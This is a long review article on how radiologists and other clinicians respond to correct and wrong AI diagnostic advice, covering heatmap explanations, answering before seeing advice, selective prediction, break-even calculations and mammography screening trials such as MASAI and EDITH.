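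Experienced users might have another reason to ignore a strange heatmap, since correct answers can come with one too. In *Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists’ performance in BI-RADS 4 classification*, radiologists found the heatmaps unintuitive at first because most of the colour lay along the edge of the lesion, while the radiologists concentrated on the lesion itself. The heatmap alone did not improve their accuracy, but combining it with the AI's certainty raised accuracy by 2.8%.

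*Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) tested whether heatmaps identify a model's errors and found that they do not. The relation between how plausible a heatmap looked and whether the model was right varied between hospitals, and for one type of network it reversed. A radiologist who had learned at one hospital to trust predictions with plausible heatmaps could therefore be worse off doing the same at another.

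The paper also gives a mathematical reason for doubting that a heatmap can serve as a second opinion. Many image networks compute a set of feature maps, each showing how strongly one visual pattern is present at each position. The network averages each map over the image, multiplies the averages by learned weights and adds them up to get the score for a disease. A class activation map, the simpler method from which Grad-CAM developed, adds up the same weighted maps without averaging them first. For such a network,

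score = *b* + average of *M* over all positions

where *M* is the value of the heatmap at each position and *b* is a constant. The heatmap is the score itself, spread out over the image. It can show that the score came from the wrong place, but it contains no separate evidence about whether the patient has the disease.

People may not pay much attention to an AI's reasons. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, clinicians and an AI each selected the features that supported a diagnosis. When they agreed on the diagnosis, clinicians trusted the AI only very slightly more if it had selected the same features (correlation 0.09, where 1 is a perfect correlation).

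Jabbour and colleagues suggest that text might explain a model better than an image does, according to Healthcare Dive. But in the skin experiment by Xu and colleagues, GPT-4V's written explanations increased the harm from wrong advice. The researchers had prompted GPT-4V to defend the diagnosis. By contrast, clinicians could hardly misread a sentence stating that the pneumonia score depended mainly on the patient's age. However, developers could write that sentence only if they already knew about the bias, and it would then be better to correct the model.

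### Explanations for scattered errors

A heatmap that highlights the wrong organ is an unusually clear sign that the model is wrong. When a model's errors are scattered, the explanation often points to a place where the disease could plausibly be, so it may make the mistake more convincing.

Prinster and colleagues (2024) compared two kinds of explanation in an experiment with 132 radiologists and 88 internal or emergency medicine physicians. Participants, most of them residents, read the eight chest radiographs from Gaube and colleagues' 2021 study, again with correct advice on six and wrong advice on two. Half saw a local explanation, which applies to the image at hand and here put boxes around the areas the AI's diagnosis was based on. The other half saw a global explanation, which is meant to convey how the AI works in general and here compared the radiograph with a typical example of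 the suggested disease. Radiologists on the research team made both kinds by hand.

| Explanation | Accuracy, correct advice | Accuracy, wrong advice | Average time on advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local (boxes) | 92.8% | 23.6% | 19 seconds |
| Global (typical example) | 85.3% | 26.1% | 23 seconds |

Boxes helped when the advice was right, but there is no sign that they helped when it was wrong. With wrong advice, the 2.5-point difference was not significant, and even if all 429 readings were independent, the true difference could be anywhere from about 11 points worse with boxes to 6 points better. The experiment had no group without an explanation and no unaided readings, so it cannot show whether either kind of explanation is better than none or how much harm the wrong advice did.

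Physicians shown boxes did worse in some cases and better in others. When the AI wrongly diagnosed a pleural plaque (a thickened patch on the lung's lining), 3 of 23 physicians with boxes gave the right diagnosis, compared with 9 of 30 with a typical example. When the AI missed a broken rib and reported a nodule, 6 of 27 physicians with boxes were right, compared with 2 of 31 without them.

Prinster and colleagues also measured "simple trust", or how quickly physicians aligned their diagnosis with the advice. Physicians aligned faster with boxes, whether the advice was correct or wrong. This suggests that boxes raised accuracy with correct advice partly by making physicians accept advice faster, which does not protect them when the advice is wrong. Physicians' ratings of the AI's usefulness did not differ significantly between the two explanations, so asking users which display they prefer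 would not have revealed the effect.

Accuracy with wrong advice was well below the 50% for radiologists and 38% for other physicians in the 2021 experiment, although the radiographs were the same. Stricter scoring probably explains part of the difference, since Prinster and colleagues required the right diagnosis, whereas the earlier study counted any answer that disagreed with the wrong one as correct. The software used by Prinster and colleagues also filled in the AI's diagnosis as the default answer, so accepting it took less effort than writing another.

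The researchers randomly chose the confidence the AI displayed, between 65% and 94%, so it didn't indicate whether the advice was right. When the advice was correct, boxes helped radiologists only if the displayed confidence was low, and other physicians only if it was high.

### Annotations, attributes and introductory videos

The evidence that annotated radiographs help comes partly from an experiment that included no wrong advice. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023), in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, gave 222 physicians correct diagnoses, with or without a mark on the image showing where the problem was. The mark improved the average performance of internal and emergency physicians by 5.7%. Radiologists did 3.4% better with it, which could be due to chance. The result shows that annotations can help less specialised doctors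 take up correct advice, but not whether the same marks would help them reject a mistake.

Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues tested explanations with three groups of radiologists in the first of their two mammography experiments. One group saw only the suggested BI-RADS category, another could also open a heatmap, and a third could open both a heatmap and a list of attributes, such as the shape and margin of a mass and the patient's age. Radiologists in all three groups followed both correct and wrong suggestions, and the explanations did little to overcome the influence of the wrong suggestions.

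The second experiment gave everyone the explanations and varied the introduction. Some radiologists watched a video about the strengths of medical AI, some watched one about its pitfalls, others watched one covering both, and a control group watched none. None of the videos did much to stop radiologists from following wrong suggestions. The researchers had reason to expect the mixed video to work best, since some scholars argue that an ambivalent attitude protects against both blind acceptance and blind rejection.

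This is weaker evidence than 2,760 decisions would usually provide, because the 92 radiologists in the two experiments were split into seven groups of about 13 and all saw the same eight wrong suggestions. The experiments could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The videos were also about medical AI in general, which may be why they had less effect than the explicit warning about a particular aid in *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*.

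*A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (2026) compared several displays and gave physicians one correct and one wrong AI diagnosis with each. Across displays, 50% trusted the wrong diagnoses. Heatmaps led to the most false diagnoses. A box with a written report did best, but 32% of diagnoses were false and another 20% were partly false. Because each display was tested with only one wrong diagnosis, the ranking may reflect differences between the images as much as differences between the explanations.

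Some evidence is more favourable to explanations. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, radiologists looked for lung lesions on 50 chest radiographs. Their balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, was 83.8% in the group whose AI explained its advice and 79.1% in the group whose AI did not. Both groups found 90.4% of the diseased cases. If that is their sensitivity, specificity must have been about 77% with explanations and 68% without. The explanations may have helped radiologists dismiss the AI's false alarms, or they may have made radiologists more willing to believe the AI when it correctly found no lesion. Separate results for correct and wrong advice would distinguish the two.

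A review of the field, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, rated only eight studies, or 15.7%, as having a low risk of bias. In one of them, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans with 82.5% accuracy without AI, 87.7% with an AI's prediction and 88.5% with a heatmap added. The gain from adding the heatmap was not significant, so most of the benefit came from the prediction.

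The table summarises the experiments that compared displays.

| Experiment | Comparison | With correct advice | With wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jabbour and colleagues | Heatmap or none | 1.5 points better | 2.3 points better, not significant |
| Prinster and colleagues | Boxes or a typical example | 7.5 points better | 2.5 points worse, not significant |
| Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues | Heatmap, heatmap with attributes, or neither | Little effect | Little effect |
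| Gaube and colleagues (2023) | Annotation or none | Radiologists 3.4% better (not significant), others 5.7% better | Not tested |
| *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* | Explanation or none | 4.7 points better for all advice together | Not separated |

The figures for Jabbour and colleagues in the column for correct advice refer to the standard model, which was presumably wrong on occasion.

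### Answering before the advice appears

Another way to protect readers is to make them record an answer before they see the advice. They then have to search the image without help, and they can easily see whether the advice disagrees with their answer.

*Who Goes First?* (2022) had 19 veterinary radiologists identify findings on animal X-rays with AI advice. Those who had to answer before seeing the advice agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, so answering first would probably reduce both the gain from correct advice and the harm from wrong advice. They also found the advice less useful.

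Radiologists who had answered before seeing the AI's suggestion were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it. This is an unwelcome side effect, because disagreement means either the reader or the AI is wrong, which is a good reason to ask someone else. A clinic that makes readers answer first could automatically send these cases to a second reader.

The other experiments with wrong advice give little reason to expect much from having readers answer before they see the AI's suggestion. The order seemed to make little difference to the breast radiologists in Pesapane and colleagues' study or to the public in Xu and colleagues' study. In most of the skin experiments, readers answered first and still gave up many correct diagnoses.

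Looking at the image first, without recording an answer, may protect even less against wrong advice. Prinster and colleagues showed physicians the advice only after they had opened the radiograph and indicated that they were ready, but when the advice was wrong, only about a quarter of diagnoses were right.

### Withholding the wrong predictions

If clinicians can't recognise wrong advice, the software could use selective prediction, which withholds advice that is likely to be wrong and tells the user it has done so. Developers usually estimate the benefit by simulation, combining clinicians' results with AI on the cases where it gives advice and their results without AI on the rest. This assumes that clinicians who know the AI has withheld its prediction will decide just as they would if there were no AI.

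*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, by Jabbour and several of the same colleagues, tested that assumption with 259 clinicians, who treated patients with acute respiratory failure. They used antibiotics for pneumonia, diuretics (drugs that remove excess fluid) for heart failure and steroids for COPD. A patient could need any combination of these treatments or none.

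Each clinician treated three patients without AI and then six with it. The researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see all the AI's predictions and the other 134 to see the message "the model defers to you" in place of some predictions. The AI had made three predictions for each of 45 real patients, and the researchers chose 28 of these 135 to withhold. They included some correct predictions, about 11% of the 28, to imitate a slightly imperfect system.

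The results below cover only these 28 predictions, so all three columns refer to the same diagnoses in the same patients.

| Measure | No AI | Predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unnecessary treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Necessary treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Seeing the mostly wrong predictions lowered accuracy by 12 points. Withholding them recovered five points, and the remaining seven-point gap from unaided decisions was not significant. Based on accuracy alone, withholding appears to have largely worked.

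Withholding predictions almost eliminated the extra unnecessary treatments, but clinicians still missed 42% of the necessary ones, significantly more than the 31% they missed without AI. For patients who needed treatment, the AI had wrongly rated the disease as unlikely in most of the withheld predictions. Telling clinicians that the AI had no prediction, instead of showing them this false reassurance, did not help these patients.

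These percentages are estimates from separate statistical models and do not fit together exactly. With predictions withheld, clinicians correctly judged 58% of necessary treatments and 59% of unnecessary ones, so their overall accuracy could not be 55% if all three figures were simple proportions. The 55% is uncertain, with a confidence interval of 40% to 69%. The rise in missed treatments is more informative.

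### Why silence was not neutral

Clinicians may have taken the message to mean that the AI had detected no disease. The researchers tried to prevent this by requiring everyone in the group with withheld predictions to select, before continuing, a statement that the AI might or might not have predicted the condition. But people can choose the right statement in a quiz and still feel reassured when treating a patient. Mammogram readers reacted similarly to images without marks.

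Another possible explanation is that the predictions still visible influenced clinicians. A clinician who sees a high score for heart failure and a deferral on pneumonia may attribute the patient's breathing problem to heart failure without considering whether pneumonia is also present. The researchers call this availability bias, the tendency to judge something more likely if it comes to mind easily.

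If this second explanation is right, the problem may be smaller for software that gives a single answer per image. The paper cites a wildlife conservation experiment by Bondi and colleagues (2022) in which participants saw either all of the AI's output or none of it, and withholding the output did reduce the harm from the AI's mistakes. A mole classifier that gives one diagnosis is closer to that experiment, while a chest radiograph product that reports many findings is closer to the respiratory failure experiment, because withholding one finding leaves the others visible.

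Familiarity with AI might also matter. Clinicians who had never used a decision-support tool missed necessary treatments 13 points more often when predictions were withheld than when they worked without AI. For clinicians who had used one, the increase was only two points. The researchers did not test this difference for significance. The experienced users were also older and more often physicians and men, so something other than experience could explain the difference.

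Clinicians rated the patients as slightly harder to treat when the AI withheld predictions, at 1.27 on a four-point scale compared with 1.17 without AI. They therefore seem to have noticed that a prediction was being withheld. This did not make them more cautious about missing a treatment, which in acute respiratory failure may do more damage than giving an unnecessary one.

### An AI that knew when it was wrong

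The researchers used the patients' true diagnoses to decide which predictions to withhold, so that they could study how clinicians respond to withheld advice without also testing a method for finding errors. Hospitals can't choose predictions to withhold this way, because the true diagnosis isn't yet known when clinicians need the advice.

A real system has to estimate which of its predictions are wrong, usually from their uncertainty. It will hide some correct predictions, which reduces the gain, and show some wrong ones. The 55% accuracy therefore reflects a nearly ideal filter, and a real one would probably do worse with the same clinicians.

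Filtering out uncertain predictions is least suited to a systematically biased model, which can make wrong predictions with high confidence. The models in the 2023 experiment gave high scores to every patient who met the rule, so such a filter would not have hidden the resulting errors.

A hospital that discovered the rule could withhold predictions for the affected patients, for example by hiding the pneumonia score for everyone aged 80 or older until the manufacturer corrected the model. That would stop the false warnings, but if clinicians read a missing score as reassurance, more of these patients could go without antibiotics they need. Before hospitals rely on such a measure, researchers could compare the deferral message with an explicit instruction to check for pneumonia, and with a display that omits all three scores. The share of missed treatments in each group would show whether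 the wording or the remaining scores cause the problem.

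## Weighing the harm of wrong advice against the gain from correct advice

Whether a product helps on balance depends on how much wrong advice lowers readers' accuracy, how much correct advice raises it, and how often the advice is correct. Wrong advice can lower accuracy by 30 percentage points on the images it accompanies and still do little damage overall, if it is rare and readers benefit from the rest of the advice.

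### The break-even share

Suppose the advice is right in a share *a* of cases, the gain from correct advice is *G* points and the harm from wrong advice is *H* points. Then

net change in accuracy = *aG* − (1 − *a*)*H*

The AI neither helps nor harms when the two terms are equal, which happens at

break-even share = *H* / (*G* + *H*)

In the earlier example with 40 images, the gain was 10 points and the harm was 30. One wrong suggestion therefore cancels the benefit of three correct ones, and the advice has to be right 75% of the time to break even.

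| Share of advice that is right | Points gained | Points lost | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 7.0 | 9.0 | −2.0 |
| 75% | 7.5 | 7.5 | 0 |
| 85% | 8.5 | 4.5 | +4.0 |
| 95% | 9.5 | 1.5 | +8.0 |

The 70% row shows the experiment's actual results, with 12 of the 40 suggestions wrong and overall accuracy falling from 67% to 65%. If the same readers responded the same way to a product that was right 95% of the time, their accuracy would rise by eight percentage points. A hospital can therefore take *G* and *H* from a reader study with planted errors, but it should take *a* from the product's record on the hospital's own patients.

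The harm in that example could plausibly have been anywhere from 9 to 51 points, so the break-even share could be anywhere from 47% to 84%. But if 95% of the advice is right, the net change stays between about +7 and +9 points across that range, because few images carry wrong advice. The net effect of an accurate product depends mostly on the gain, so a study also needs enough images with correct advice to measure the gain precisely.

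By the same calculation, the AI had to be right about 60% of the time for the dermatologists in Maron and colleagues' experiment to break even, and 63% of the time for the GPs' diagnoses in Micocci and colleagues' experiment. It was right about 80% of the time in both, so readers gained on average even though they lost many correct answers when it was wrong.

### Radiographers and X-rays of the upper limb

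A poor AI can also have a positive net effect. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, tested one with 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers (the professionals who take X-ray images), most of them working or studying in the UK or Ireland. Participants judged whether images of upper-limb bones, such as those of the hand, wrist and elbow, showed anything abnormal.

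The researchers had trained their own network on a large public collection of X-rays. It did well on test images from that collection but much worse on the 21 examinations in the experiment, which came from an Australian hospital. Each participant received three of these examinations at random and answered without AI, then after seeing a heatmap, and then after seeing the AI's diagnosis and confidence. The table shows the change from the first answer to the last.

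| Participants | AI right | AI wrong | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | +13.4 points | −4.8 points | 26% |
| Students | +13.0 points | −9.6 points | 42% |
| Qualified radiographers | +14.7 points | −4.3 points | 23% |

Rainey and colleagues report net gains of 4.4 points for students and 7.5 for qualified radiographers. The formula gives exactly these figures if the AI was right on 13 of the 21 examinations. The paper's text gives this number as 12, but its averages and the numbers of examinations in its statistical tests fit 13.

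The break-even shares are low partly because participants had a lot of room to improve. On the examinations that the AI got right, their unaided accuracy was 49%, no better than chance. About 43% of them took part on a mobile phone, which is poorly suited to finding fractures.

An AI that is right 26% of the time should not be considered good enough, because with only two possible answers, users could do better by reversing everything it told them. The break-even share assumes that people would respond to such an AI as they did to one that was right about 60% of the time, and they probably would not. Trust in AI, on a scale from 0 to 5, fell by 0.7 points in both groups over only three examinations.

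The two accuracy figures also measure different things. Participants judged one image at a time before seeing the AI's output, but their final answer covered the whole examination, which contained two or more images. A fracture may be visible from one angle and hidden from another, so seeing every view should have improved accuracy even without an AI diagnosis.

If seeing every view alone added five points, the true gain from correct advice for all participants would be 8.4 points, the true harm from wrong advice would be 9.8, and the break-even share of correct advice would be 54% instead of 26%. The students' net gain would become a small loss. The researchers asked participants to judge the whole examination just before showing them the AI's diagnosis, but left those answers out of the analysis. Including them would help separate the effect of the diagnosis from the effect of seeing every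 view.

### Cancers that the software misses

In screening, the calculation must be done separately for women with and without cancer, because software that called every woman healthy would be right more than 99% of the time and find no cancers. For sensitivity, *a* is therefore the share of cancers that the AI detects.

In the experiment by Taib and colleagues, readers' sensitivity for the cancers that the AI missed fell by 32 percentage points. If a product misses 10% of cancers, a drop of that size lowers overall sensitivity by 3.2 points. Readers then have to gain about 3.6 points on the other 90% to make up for it.

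| Share of cancers the AI misses | Overall sensitivity lost | Gain needed on the other cancers |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.6 points | 1.7 points |
| 10% | 3.2 points | 3.6 points |
| 20% | 6.4 points | 8.0 points |
| 30% | 9.6 points | 13.7 points |

The gain needed to offset the loss rises faster than the share of cancers the AI misses, because fewer cancers remain where readers can make it up. That gain may even be impossible. Readers who, on their own, already find 90% of the cancers the AI catches can gain at most ten points on them, which would not be enough if the AI missed 30%.

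These figures are rough, mainly because the 32-point loss comes from ten readers and 14 cancers. With a margin of error of 20 points either way, the gain needed for a product that misses 10% of cancers could be from 1.3 to 5.8 points.

The loss also depends on which cancers the AI misses. If a product mostly missed cancers that readers would find only 20% of the time without AI, their detection rate for those cancers could fall by at most 20 percentage points. The loss per reader may be larger in the clinic, where cancer is much rarer. However, many programmes have two radiologists read each mammogram, and the second may find what the first missed. The second reading protects less if both radiologists see the same AI output.

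*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* offers a partial check. The AI in that experiment missed 31% of the cancers, so a 32-point drop in sensitivity on those cancers would have lowered overall sensitivity by about ten points, before counting any gain from correct advice. The team's sensitivity fell by only six points, so either correct advice made up part of the loss or the drop on the cancers the AI missed was smaller than 32 points.

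### Costs, trust and patient groups

The formula gives all mistakes equal weight, but a missed cancer usually matters far more than an unnecessary recall. Suppose AI raises sensitivity by five percentage points and lowers specificity by one among 10,000 women, 50 of whom have cancer. Radiologists would find 2.5 more cancers and raise about 100 more false alarms, or 40 for each extra cancer. Overall accuracy would fall by about one percentage point, but a screening programme might accept this trade-off. A study should therefore report the changes in sensitivity and specificity separately, so that each programme can decide how many more false alarms it would accept to find one more cancer.

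*G* and *H* may also depend on *a*, because people who rarely see an AI make a mistake may check it less. In the 40-image example, improving the AI from 90% to 95% right would raise the net change from +6 to +8 if readers behaved as before. If growing trust doubled the harm to 60 points, the net change would be only +6.5. More trust might also increase the gain, so its overall effect could be positive or negative. AuntMinnie quotes an editorial by Abbasi and Giess that calls for studies of how the interaction changes as radiologists gain experience with AI in practice.

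Training could push readers in the other direction. Rainey and colleagues recommend showing users examples of an AI's mistakes so they learn when to distrust it. Suppose this training halved the harm in the 40-image example, from 30 points to 15, but also made readers slightly more reluctant to accept correct advice, reducing the gain from 10 points to 8. If the advice were right 70% of the time, the training would turn a two-point loss into a gain of about one point. If it were right 95% of the time, the training would reduce the net gain from 8 points to about 7. Researchers who test a warning or a new display should therefore measure its effect on both the gain and the harm.

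An average can also hide harm to some patients. With AI, the students in the radiography experiment improved by 4.4 points overall, but they missed more abnormalities, and their accuracy on abnormal examinations fell from 63.3% to 59.9%. The overall improvement came entirely from fewer false alarms on normal examinations, where accuracy rose from 39.9% to 50.0%. The qualified radiographers instead improved by 16.4 points on abnormal examinations, with almost no change on normal ones.

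Systematically biased models concentrate the harm in one group. The model from the previous section is right for 90% of younger patients and 40% of those over 80, who make up a tenth of all patients. If correct advice raises accuracy by 10 percentage points and wrong advice lowers it by 30 in both groups, accuracy rises by 6 points for younger patients and falls by 14 for the oldest, while the average for everyone rises by 4. A hospital that looked only at the average would conclude that the model works. It should calculate the net change separately for any group in which the AI performs worse, including when it assesses biased models like those Jabbour and colleagues tested.

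### A working product in the laboratory

Studies of working products usually report the net effect, not the gain and harm separately. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (Gommers, Verboom and colleagues, 2025), 12 breast screening radiologists read 150 mammograms, half of them from women with cancer, with and without a commercial AI.

The average area under the curve improved clearly, from 0.93 to 0.97. Sensitivity rose from 81.7% to 87.2% and specificity from 89.0% to 91.1%, but neither change was statistically significant.

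The result is good evidence that the product helped these radiologists on balance, but it sets no useful limit on the harm from wrong advice. If the AI missed 10% of the cancers and its misses did no harm, a gain of about 6 points on the other cancers would produce the observed rise in sensitivity. The gain would have to be about 10 points if each miss did as much harm as in the experiment by Taib and colleagues.

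The researchers also tracked the radiologists' eye movements. With AI, they looked closely at 9.5% of the breast area instead of 11.1%, and spent 5.4 seconds instead of 4.4 on the region containing the lesion. Gommers and colleagues call this a more efficient search, which it is when the AI marks the right place. If the cancer lies elsewhere, a narrower search makes it easier to miss, and an average over all the images would not show this.

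In RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms*, Gommers acknowledges that radiologists could rely too much on wrong suggestions but considers the risk relatively low, because AI can read mammograms as well as radiologists do. But equal accuracy isn't enough to show that the risk is low. An AI that only matched these radiologists' unaided sensitivity would miss about 18% of the cancers. A 32-point loss in sensitivity on those cancers would lower overall sensitivity by nearly six points, about as much as the whole rise in sensitivity. The loss would be smaller if the AI and the radiologists tended to miss the same cancers, so the harm depends on how often the AI misses a cancer that the reader would have found.

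This result, like those from other enriched test sets, may not hold in a clinic. Wolfe, quoted in Diagnostic Imaging (2025), points out that even if AI removed half of the examinations from radiologists' workload, the share of women with cancer among the rest would only double, from about 0.4% to 0.8%.

### General radiologists in ordinary practice

A study published in *Radiology* in July 2026 followed a commercial system in use across the United States. The study covered more than 577,000 mammograms from 109 sites, according to Axente (2026) in *Study Shows AI Can Bring Specialist-Level Breast Cancer Detection to More Patients*. Axente and the study's lead author, McCabe, both work for DeepHealth, the company that makes the system.

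*Mammography Study Suggests AI Can Bolster the Ability of General Radiologists* (Hall, 2026) gives the results for 60 general radiologists and 35 breast imaging specialists.

| Measure, general radiologists | Standard care | With AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected per 1,000 examinations | 3.76 | 4.99 |
| Women recalled | 9.06% | 10.40% |
| Recalled women who had cancer | 3.38% | 3.89% |

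The general radiologists' detection rate with the system was similar to the specialists' rate of 4.76 per 1,000, and the specialists did not improve significantly. For every 1,000 women, the general radiologists found about 1.2 more cancers and recalled about 13 more women, or roughly ten extra false alarms per extra cancer. These are adjusted rates from ordinary practice without random assignment, so differences between the women may explain part of the change.

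The study cannot show how many cancers radiologists missed because the AI had missed them, since the researchers had no data on false negatives or on cancers that appeared after a negative screening. A detection rate can rise even if the AI's wrong all-clears cause some misses, as long as its correct marks cause a greater number of detections.

The system also had a second stage, the Safeguard Review. If the AI flagged an examination as suspicious but the radiologist did not recall the woman, a breast imaging expert looked at the examination again. This review can catch a cancer when a radiologist rejects a correct warning, which increases the gain from correct advice, but it cannot catch a cancer that the AI did not flag. The researchers acknowledge that knowing about the review may also have changed how often radiologists recalled women.

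In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, Pesapane contrasts the study by McCabe and colleagues with the experiment by Taib and colleagues, published a week earlier in the same journal. Pesapane argues that the two point in opposite directions because of the human reader, not the algorithm. Readers do matter, but both results could be true of the same radiologists using the same software, because Taib and colleagues measured the harm on cancers that the AI had missed, while McCabe and colleagues measured the net effect on all examinations, most of which presumably had correct advice.

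Pesapane has better support for recommending that hospitals evaluate the clinician and the model as a pair. Experience with older computer-aided detection supports this recommendation: US hospitals adopted it widely and insurers paid for it, but later studies of hundreds of thousands of women did not find the expected benefit.

### Screening trials

Randomised trials can detect some of the missed cancers that the general-radiologist study could not. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or standard reading by two radiologists. The AI determined whether one or two radiologists read each examination and marked suspicious findings for them.

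| Outcome | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Interval cancers are cancers not detected at screening but diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of the last one. They include any visible tumour that a radiologist overlooked after a reassuring AI score, so a large net harm from false-negative advice should have raised their number. In the trial, the rate was slightly lower with AI, at 0.88 times the rate with standard reading, but the 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18 does not rule out a modest increase.

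MASAI is the strongest evidence that AI-supported screening can work well at the error rate of a real product. It does not isolate the effect of wrong advice, because a falsely low score could both reassure the radiologist and remove the second reader. Researchers could run the AI on the control group's mammograms after the fact and compare how often radiologists in each group found cancers with low AI scores. A lower rate in the AI group would show the combined effect of reassurance and fewer readers in a real screening programme.

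Bahl (2026), in *Breast Imaging in Focus*, describes a Spanish trial that gave the AI more authority. Researchers compared standard reading by two radiologists with an AI-based strategy in about 31,000 women. In the AI-based strategy, the AI cleared the roughly 70% of examinations with the lowest risk scores without any radiologist seeing them, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support. This strategy found 7.3 cancers per 1,000 examinations, compared with 6.3 for standard reading, and reduced the radiologists' workload by 64%, but it increased recalls by 14.8%.

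This trial was paired, not randomised, and it did not test automation bias. When the AI wrongly clears an examination that no radiologist reads, nobody can correct the error, so the programme misses every cancer in that group that radiologists would have found. If they would have found 71% of those cancers, as in the experiment by Taib and colleagues, the loss is 71 percentage points instead of 32. The higher detection rate shows that gains elsewhere more than made up for such losses.

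England has started a much larger trial, EDITH, which will include nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). The trial's registration, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), gives a target of 660,000. According to the registration, the researchers will randomly assign whole clinic days and compare using two human readers with using AI to replace the second reader or to sort the examinations. Neither comparison directly tests how a radiologist responds to wrong advice. To study that, the researchers would need to record what the AI showed each radiologist and whether the radiologist saw it before deciding.
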